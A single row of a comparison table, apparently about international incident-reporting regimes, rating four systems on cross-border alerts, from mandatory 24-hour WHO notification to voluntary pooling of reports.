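| Cross-border alerts | Best: governments must tell WHO within 24 hours of assessing a possible emergency | Fair: countries pool reports in a WHO database, which suits slow analysis better than urgent warnings | Fair: countries share lessons through a UN agency, but mainly to prevent future accidents | Good: a coordinator can warn companies in several countries at once, but no worldwide treaty requires it |
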